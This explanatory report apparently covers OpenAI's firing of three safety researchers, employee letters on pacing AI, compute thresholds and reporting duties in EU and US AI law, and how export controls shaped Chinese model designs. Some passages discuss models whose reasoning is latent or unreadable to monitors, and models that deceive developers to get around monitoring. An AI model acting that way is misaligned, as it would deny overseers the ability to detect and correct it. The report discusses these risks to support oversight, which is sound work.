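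On 1 September, *The Information* published its story about Astra's architecture, and OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

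They say OpenAI gave them different reasons and put nothing in writing. In posts quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, Korbak said the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, although he was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email.

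Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied to these accusations in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of the leak and said it had damaged their work on an agreement between companies. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, they wrote, she reported it within minutes. Greenblatt has also denied leaking confidential information.

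OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that their advocacy had nothing to do with the firings. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's 9 October statement, which refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". A spokeswoman later said that Signal was not an approved channel, that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct". It hasn't published the details.

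Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them for their safety work, and they were campaigning against opaque designs just before their dismissal. The timing doesn't prove this, because people who campaign about a secret architecture, and talk to outsiders as part of that work, are also obvious suspects when its details leak. OpenAI could have acted on a sincere but mistaken suspicion, or on evidence it has kept private. Understanding AI points out that a company that had punished dissent would have strong reasons to deny it, so the denial alone is weak evidence. No court or independent investigator appears to have made a finding.

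Remaining employees have to decide what is safe to say without knowing which account is true. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. That fear would undermine Redwood Research's plan to have outside evaluators interview staff.

OpenAI accepts the central request in principle. It agreed in its statement that preserving monitorability needs "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but didn't make one. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a six-person Apollo team will spend four months examining, among other things, whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developers. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms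 it or Apollo can establish it independently.

All three researchers objected that this fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators access like an employee's. Zvi agrees, noting that the assessments are short and that the assessors can't read internal discussions on Slack. Anthropic has offered METR broader access, but its general instruction that staff share information doesn't cover model architectures. So even Anthropic's arrangement gives outsiders no routine access to the information they would most need to spot a change of paradigm early.

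Earlier warnings at OpenAI suggest that employees can argue from inside for years before a company acts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in 2022. In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. The earlier warnings may have helped the company decide what to fix, but they evidently weren't enough to make it act.

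### Collective pressure on pace and design

Employees have acted together most visibly on the pace of AI. On 28 July 2026, staff from several leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. It argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026) reported over 1,200 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August.

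Zvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Wang later put the number of signatures at 1,386 and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier laboratory employees. OpenAI accounted for 394 of the signatures.

The letter asked for the means to slow down without calling for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi says he thinks this was essential to its success, because people could sign without agreeing on when to use those means or how severe the danger was. Comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* support this. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI worried about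 excessive governance.

The letter was also an unusual kind of employee pressure because many of the bosses signed it, including Dario Amodei, Pachocki and Mark Chen. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In September, Amodei and Altman publicly called for pacing the frontier. The letter probably helped popularize the term and made it easier for executives to take that position. But the Hugging Face investigation and a widely read resignation by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon came in between, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

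No comparable public letter on design seems to exist. The closest equivalents are the 2025 position paper and Balesni's internal proposal, which a much smaller group discussed in private. Balesni also argued publicly that avoiding latent reasoning is one of the most important steps the industry can take to reduce the risk of human extinction.

It is harder for employees to act collectively over a model's design than over the pace of AI development. Anyone can discuss pace without revealing a secret, but an engineer who publicly objects to a specific architecture may have to disclose that the company is working on it. Many employees also don't know what the next model will look like. Those who do may disagree about whether it is dangerous for a model's reasoning to become slightly less readable, and may already have spent months on the project.

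If a few dozen of the engineers who know how to train a company's next model refused to build a fully latent reasoner, they could delay it even if the rest of the staff said nothing. The company would find them harder to replace than general safety researchers. No such refusal has become public at any leading laboratory.

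## Compute thresholds and reporting duties in AI law

A legislature can require every large developer to assess its models and report what it finds, whereas employees can object only to designs they know about and can be dismissed. The European Union and three American states have passed such laws, and all four use training compute to decide which models are covered. Although none of the laws is meant to make AI easier to align, their compute thresholds give developers a reason to prefer designs that stay below them, and those designs may be easier or harder to oversee.

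### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Start date | What developers add to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, private synthetic data |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | Same as California |
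| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | January 2027 | Probably the same as California |

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total training compute before pretraining starts. If they expect to cross the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by up to 30 per cent.

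Developers must generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a model writes 100 practice examples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of reward models. They count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so training with less precise numbers saves money without lowering the total.

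The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't mention synthetic data, and neither does the amended law in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both laws place most duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

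Illinois modelled its law on California's, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The main difference is that Illinois requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. Neither of the other states requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Estimating training compute

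Most of a transformer's computation is multiplying numbers by parameters and adding the results. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter used, or 2 FLOP per parameter.

In training, the algorithm then works backwards through the network to find out how to reduce the error. For each parameter, it calculates how the error depends on that parameter, and also how the error depends on the number that the parameter multiplied, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. Each of these takes another multiplication and addition, for 4 more FLOP. If the model uses N parameters per token and trains on D tokens, the total is

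C ≈ (2 + 4) × N × D = 6ND

The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. This part uses no parameters and adds little compute unless the texts are very long.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

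6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is only a third of the threshold, even though DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most of the benchmarks it used. Two models of similar ability can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Which designs the count favours

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so it stores many more parameters than it uses for any one token. The threshold favours this design because developers count the operations a model performs, not the parameters it stores. With all 671 billion parameters included, the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP for V3. The Commission's version of the formula does use total parameters, but it is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek chose the design for its efficiency, and the legal advantage doesn't obviously help alignability, because a mixture of experts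 needs to write out its reasoning about as much as an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers.

Even more compute goes uncounted in distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent". Suppose a student model uses 30 billion parameters per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A parent with 300 billion parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens, which adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The Commission lets developers leave out the parent's training, so the total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU threshold, even if the parent took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

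This discount may not apply to a company that distils its own model. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's life cycle, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that smaller variants keep the larger model's general-purpose status. New York's legislature originally covered distilled models directly if they cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the definition in the amended law has no such clause. The discount probably harms alignability slightly, since OpenAI found that training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought.

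None of the four thresholds counts the computation a model uses after release, which favours a smaller model that reasons at length over a larger one that answers quickly. This probably helps oversight when the reasoning is in text, since OpenAI found that a small model with a long chain of thought was easier to monitor than a stronger one that wrote little. However, the thresholds also exclude latent reasoning after release, so a developer could let a looped model repeat its layers more often in use than in training without raising the count.

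Loops do count during training, but 6ND misses them if N includes each parameter only once. For the recurrent-depth model that Geiping and colleagues trained, with 3.5 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, but the actual figure was roughly 10^23, about six times as much. The Commission's more general methods would include the extra computation. One multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each, and the other multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. A correct count therefore brings a looped model to the threshold sooner than an unlooped one with the same number of parameters. This mildly favours readable reasoning, although a model with extra layers instead of loops would face the same burden.

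The threshold most disadvantages designs that give up efficiency for readability. Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Matching a dense model trained with 10^23 FLOP would therefore take 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so a weak but readable model could fall under rules written for the most powerful ones. Its developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it is much less capable than the most advanced models. But the Commission doesn't accept safety mitigations as a reason for exemption, so the developer of a highly capable model would still have these duties even if people could read the model's reasoning.

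LawZero's plan to rewrite its training data would also add to the EU count. If a 30-billion-parameter model rewrote 15 trillion tokens, producing the new text would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9 per cent of the threshold. LawZero could exclude this compute from the count by making the rewritten data public, which would also help other researchers.

The EU rules on modifying someone else's model favour the dominant design more directly. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt Llama and stay exempt, while one that used the same amount to train a new architecture from scratch would presumably face the full systemic-risk duties.

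### Whether to regulate by compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. Developers can estimate compute before training, when nobody can yet test the model, and outsiders can check the figure against the chips and electricity used. A high threshold also spares small developers from expensive assessments. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models would then determine what safeguards they need.

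Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to rely on fixed thresholds. Better data, distillation and tools can all make a model more capable with little extra training. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B from the year before. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so Llama took about a fifth of the compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

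This argument is stronger against relying on a fixed compute threshold than against using one as a first filter. A filter can miss some models and still be useful if it catches the most capable ones. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. That safeguard works only if officials notice the model, which is harder when its developer didn't have to notify them.

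Toby Ord raises a more serious objection to the filter itself in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If developers increasingly improve performance by using more computation to answer each question, training compute no longer shows how capable a deployed system is. The same model might use 1,000 tokens on an ordinary question and a million on a difficult one, with no change in its training compute. Regulators can't know in advance how much computation a customer will pay for.

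Ord distinguishes inference after release from inference that developers use during training, for example to produce better examples for the next model to learn from. The EU rules partly cover inference during training, because developers have to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. None of the thresholds counts extra computation after release.

Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a trigger for regulation such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. A company would then have the same duties whatever architecture it used, and couldn't escape them by moving computation from training to inference.

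The American states have partly adopted this approach by combining a compute threshold with a revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, New York replaced a definition of large developers based on compute with one based on revenue. But revenue is a poor measure for a company that does research but sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could train a frontier model without counting as a large frontier developer. A test based on research spending would avoid this problem. It would also remove the bias against inefficient but readable designs, though it wouldn't give anyone a reason to build them.

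### Whether developers have changed their designs

No public evidence shows models clustered just below either threshold, and no leading developer appears to have said it changed a design to avoid one. Clustering would be hard to detect because many companies keep their training compute secret and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even an official estimate of 9 × 10^24 could, with the permitted error, be for a model that used 1.17 × 10^25.

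A model may also fall near the compute threshold because 70 billion parameters is a popular size. Apertus, the open model from Swiss universities, has that many parameters and took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Meta's Llama 3 70B is the same size and trained on about as many tokens, so its total is nearly identical. Meta was clearly not avoiding the threshold, since it went on to release a 405-billion-parameter model that exceeded it.

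Frontier developers have little reason to stay below the compute thresholds. Suppose a company plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cuts it to just under 10^26 to avoid the state laws. If its competitors quadruple their compute every year, it falls about 14 months behind (log 5 / log 4 = 1.16 years). The laws would require it only to assess its models and publish documents, much of which it probably does already. A smaller company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could get under the EU threshold and fall only about 25 days behind. If thresholds have changed any designs, they were most likely those of companies like this, well behind the frontier.

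Lobbyists and governments have tried to change the rules instead. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks officials to stop counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, on the grounds that much of the data never reaches the final training set. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

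The Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026. Tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold in the following months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. A California State Assembly analysis records that legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and asked for annual recommendations instead.

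Crowell & Moring cites a projection that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a handful in 2026 to about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 in 2030. As more models exceed a fixed threshold, staying below it becomes less practical for any company that wants to compete, so the threshold has even less influence on design.

### The model report to the AI Office

Reporting duties can cover a model's design more directly. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to document the architecture, the number of parameters, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can request the documents. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those that pose systemic risk.

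The EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, goes further. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks them to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release it. The report covers:

- the model's general architecture and training method, and how they differ from those of the company's earlier models
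- the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- any new architecture that substantially improves efficiency or capabilities
- information about how well safeguards work, such as whether people find the model's chain of thought harder to read

These requirements match several of the disclosures Redwood Research later requested. Under the code, a company can't report only its monitorability scores and leave out a major architecture change. The company also has to justify its decision to go ahead, which gives safety staff a formal reason to ask whether a new design weakens monitoring.

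OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, according to the news site Arab48. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way. If OpenAI used recurrent depth in Astra, its model report should have described the change in general terms, even though the public system card didn't mention the architecture. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because companies can keep the full reports confidential under the code. They are expected to publish summaries only where necessary for dealing with systemic risk.

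Officials get the most useful information late. The notification at the start of training gives the estimated compute and explains how the company calculated it. That explanation might reveal looped layers if the company derived the number from its architecture, but not if it used chips and running time. The full description arrives around the time of release, when the architecture is hard to change. Companies do have to assess risks continuously, beginning when the large pretraining run starts. If they also sent the AI Office a description of the architecture with the compute estimate, officials could ask questions while the answers could still affect the design.

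Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can also ask the developer to reduce it. In principle, it could demand better monitoring of a model with latent reasoning or keep the model off the European market, but it doesn't appear to have done either.

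In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures. Arab48 reports that the Commission requested this information in late August and that the requests don't imply wrongdoing.

It is hard to tell whether the code has changed what companies disclose, because officials published it in the same month that Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report monitorability. OpenAI began reporting controllability eight months later. Either the code or the request could have prompted this, and OpenAI's own researchers were already interested in the subject.

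### Enforcing a company's own promises

The California and New York laws require much less information about design. A developer's public report on a new model must give the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but does not have to cover architecture or monitorability. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Their frameworks must explain how they manage the risk that a model gets around oversight.

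Companies can only report incidents they notice. In both states, critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A company that can read its model's reasoning will probably detect more of these cases, and so have more to report, than one that can't. Regulators who judged companies by the number of incidents they reported would therefore reward those with opaque models. They could correct for this by also asking how much misbehaviour each company's monitors miss.

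The duty of developers to follow their own frameworks may be the most promising provision for preserving readable reasoning. If a company promised in its framework to keep a model's opaque serial depth below a stated limit, it would break the law by exceeding that limit while the promise was in force. The states would thus make a voluntary commitment enforceable without choosing an architecture themselves. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the independent auditor in Illinois will check whether a developer has complied with its obligations, which should make violations harder to hide.

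But a company does not have to include such a promise, and one that does can later remove it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The fines are also small. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example of two competing laboratories, breaking an agreement to keep reasoning readable was worth $1 billion a year. A company in that position would lose far more from bad publicity or angry employees than from the fine.

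## Chip export controls and the designs of Chinese models

Compute thresholds put little pressure on frontier developers, but American export controls put far more on Chinese developers because they limit which chips a company can buy. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States introduced the controls in October 2022 to slow China's advances in AI and its military modernization. The controls were not meant to make AI easier to align, but they are still a good test of how strongly an outside constraint can shape the design of leading models.

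### What each rule limited

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was powerful and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore sold Chinese companies versions of its chips with slower links between chips but nearly the same computing speed. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, and the H800 was an H100 with links of 400 instead of 900.

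A year later, regulators replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The new rule restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as those with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their TPP per square millimetre was high enough. According to the Compute Law Blog, this second limit kept companies from wiring together many small chips to replace a big one.

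The H800 failed this test, so Nvidia made the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. It had only 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, but its links ran at the full 900 gigabytes per second and its memory was faster than the H100's. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, so the H20's fast memory made it fairly good at running models, though its low computing speed made it poor at training them.

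| Date | What the rule limited | What it left largely free | Nvidia's chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Link speed of powerful chips | Computing speed, memory | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | Computing speed and density | Link speed, memory | H20 |
| April 2025 | Memory and link speed, by licence | Weaker chips | H20, when licensed |
| January 2026 | Number of chips, with ceilings on computing and memory speed | Link speed | H200, when licensed |
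| November 2026 | Computing rented from foreign data centres | Small rentals | No new chip |

The April 2025 licence requirement led to a $5.5 billion charge for Nvidia, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government let H20 sales resume that summer. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, began case-by-case review of applications to export the much faster H200. It capped exports to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers. The policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), so Nvidia no longer has a reason to design an unusual chip for China.

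Few H200s seem to have reached mainland China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Beijing has restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic chips, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. Chinese developers now face limits from both the American and Chinese governments, which makes it harder to attribute their most recent designs to American rules.

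The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

### Moving less data between chips

DeepSeek has explained in unusual detail how it adapted to restricted chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, with eight chips in each machine. A chip could send about 160 gigabytes per second to others in the same machine, but only 40 to 50 to chips in other machines.

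In V3, each mixture-of-experts layer contains 256 specialized sub-networks, or experts, besides one that every token uses, and a router picks eight of the 256 for each token. In the researchers' example, the experts are spread over eight machines, 32 on each. If a token's eight experts were all on different machines, the slow network would have to carry it eight times. DeepSeek therefore allowed each token to use at most four machines:

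1. The router scores how well each expert suits the token.
2. It adds up the two best scores on each machine and keeps the four machines with the highest totals.
3. It picks the eight best experts on those four machines.
4. The network carries one copy of the token to each machine, and the faster internal links pass it on to the right chips.

Limited routing saves traffic between machines, but the export rule slowed the links inside them. With an unrestricted H100, the internal links would have been nominally nine times as fast as the network instead of four times, so sending one copy to a machine and forwarding it internally would have been at least as attractive. Limited routing is therefore weaker evidence of the rule's influence than it first appears.

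DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism in training is a closer match. This common technique splits each layer's calculations among several chips, which must then exchange results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues say the technique was inefficient with the H800's slower internal links.

Even with limited routing, communication would have taken about as long as calculation. DeepSeek therefore wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds small batches of text into the chain of chips from both ends. While one batch's data are travelling, the chips calculate with another. If a step needs 10 milliseconds of communication and 10 of calculation, doing them in turn takes 20 milliseconds and doing them together takes little more than 10. However, 20 of each chip's 132 processing units had to manage communication instead of doing the model's calculations.

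### Training with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with the usual 16 bits. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range. If an entire list of numbers shares one scaling factor, an outlier of 1,000 makes values of 0.001 round to zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 activations its own scaling factor, so an outlier could reduce precision only within its own group. Nvidia's chips also lose precision when they add up many 8-bit products, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to more precise hardware after every 128 products.

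Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open-source model to use 8-bit training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that in tests on two smaller models, the loss with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

The rules hadn't reduced the H800's speed at this kind of arithmetic, so they didn't create a specific need for 8-bit training, but they did limit how many chips DeepSeek had. Its network could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". With its supply limited, DeepSeek had a lot to gain from making each chip do twice as much work.

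### Multi-head latent attention

In an attention layer, each new token draws on all the earlier ones. To avoid recalculating them every time, the software stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token. The key helps determine how relevant the token is, and the value carries the information it contributes. V3 has 128 attention heads, which do this in parallel, and each uses keys and values of 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would therefore store

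2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model in May 2024, stores a compressed version instead. If h is the layer's list of numbers for a token, the model calculates

c = W₁h,  k = W₂c,  v = W₃c

where c has only 512 numbers, k and v contain the keys and values for all the heads, and the three matrices W are learned in training. The software stores c and can recover k and v from it when needed. It also stores 64 numbers that record the token's position, since the usual way of encoding position doesn't work well with this compression. The total is 512 + 64 = 576 numbers, about one fifty-seventh of 32,768.

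V3 has 61 layers and uses two bytes per number, so each token takes 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, the same figure Zhao and colleagues report. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 7 gigabytes, compared with 400 gigabytes for ordinary attention, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

MLA's memory saving is smaller when compared with real competitors, because most of them already let several heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B stores about 516,000 bytes per token, roughly seven times as much as V3, partly because it has twice as many layers. Sharing usually reduces quality somewhat, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that MLA performs better than ordinary attention.

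MLA is the most distinctive part of V3's architecture, but it saves memory, which the early rules didn't restrict. The H800 had as much memory as the H100, and the United States didn't restrict chips by memory speed until 11 months after V2 came out.

### Sparse and linear attention

Since 2025, Chinese developers have tried to reduce the computation that attention requires. With sparse attention, the model uses only some of the earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes adding this to an existing model through further training. A small "lightning indexer" scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention mechanism processes only the 2,048 with the highest scores, or 1.6 per cent of a 128,000-token text. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, but *IndexCache* (2026) puts its computation per operation at about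 a tenth of the main mechanism's.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines this with compression across tokens. The smaller V4 model has 21 layers that each select 512 compressed entries, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), and 20 that read the whole text after merging every 128 tokens into one entry, which reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries. DeepSeek reports that with a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10 per cent as much stored memory.

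Linear attention goes further and replaces the growing store with a table of fixed size, W. In the version by Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, each new token has a key k and a value v, and the table changes as follows:

W_new = WD + β(v − WDk)kᵀ

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that D makes each part of the table fade at its own rate. WDk is the faded table's prediction for the key, and β determines how much of the error to correct. If the faded table predicts 4, the true value is 10 and β is 0.5, the new prediction is 7 (for a key of length 1). With keys and values of 128 numbers, the table holds 16,384 numbers whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million.

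A fixed-size table can't keep everything, so developers usually mix linear-attention layers with full-attention ones. Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, both from 2025, used three linear layers for every full-attention layer.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, moved in the opposite direction from DeepSeek under the same export rules. Its first large open model, released in January 2025, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. That October, it returned to full attention for its M2 model. MiniMax said its hybrid models had looked as good as full-attention models on standard tests, but the larger ones were clearly weaker at complex multi-step reasoning. It also said the software for linear attention was immature.

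### Adapting V4 to Huawei's chips

DeepSeek also designed V4 to run well on different hardware. It divides the experts into small groups, or "waves". While the chips calculate with one wave, they send the tokens for the next and return the results of the last. Communication costs no extra time if

C / B ≤ 6,144

where C is the chip's computing speed in operations per second and B is its link speed in bytes per second. A chip that does 800 trillion operations per second would need links of about 130 gigabytes per second. Beyond that, DeepSeek argues, faster links bring little benefit.

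DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips and found that it ran general workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong conventional software. The result is good evidence that Huawei's chips can run V4, but not that DeepSeek trained it on them. DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version of the code.

V4 also drops the limit on how many machines a token can use, which was one of DeepSeek's best-known adaptations to the H800. DeepSeek made this change as part of reorganizing how it divides work among chips, while export controls were still in force.

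### Whether the controls caused the designs

The developers' own statements are the best evidence that the controls mattered. Zhao and colleagues write that V3's design took account of the H800's limits, and they blame regulation for the size of their cluster. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not money. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Chinese developers adjusting to scarce hardware with efficient models and software.

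But most of the basic ideas came from elsewhere. Google published a very large mixture of experts in 2020, and the French company Mistral released an open one in December 2023. DeepSeek presents its version as a refinement with smaller experts. A Google researcher proposed sharing keys and values among attention heads in 2019, and Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before V3. Moonshot and Alibaba built their linear attention on a method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia.

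Everyone also wants cheaper models. Zhao and colleagues say that models' memory needs have been growing by more than 1,000 per cent a year while the capacity of fast memory has been growing by less than 50 per cent, which is a problem for developers in any country. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, released in September 2024, used neither a mixture of experts nor MLA. If the chip shortage had determined architecture, Chinese companies would probably have made more similar choices.

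The shortage also affected some companies less than others. DeepSeek's parent company had already built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, and other companies could rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance was one of the biggest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Smuggling added an unknown number of chips. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026) describes one American investigation involving H100s and H200s worth $160 million.

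No econometric study appears to have measured how export controls affect the architecture of AI models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies even spent more on research and filed more patents.

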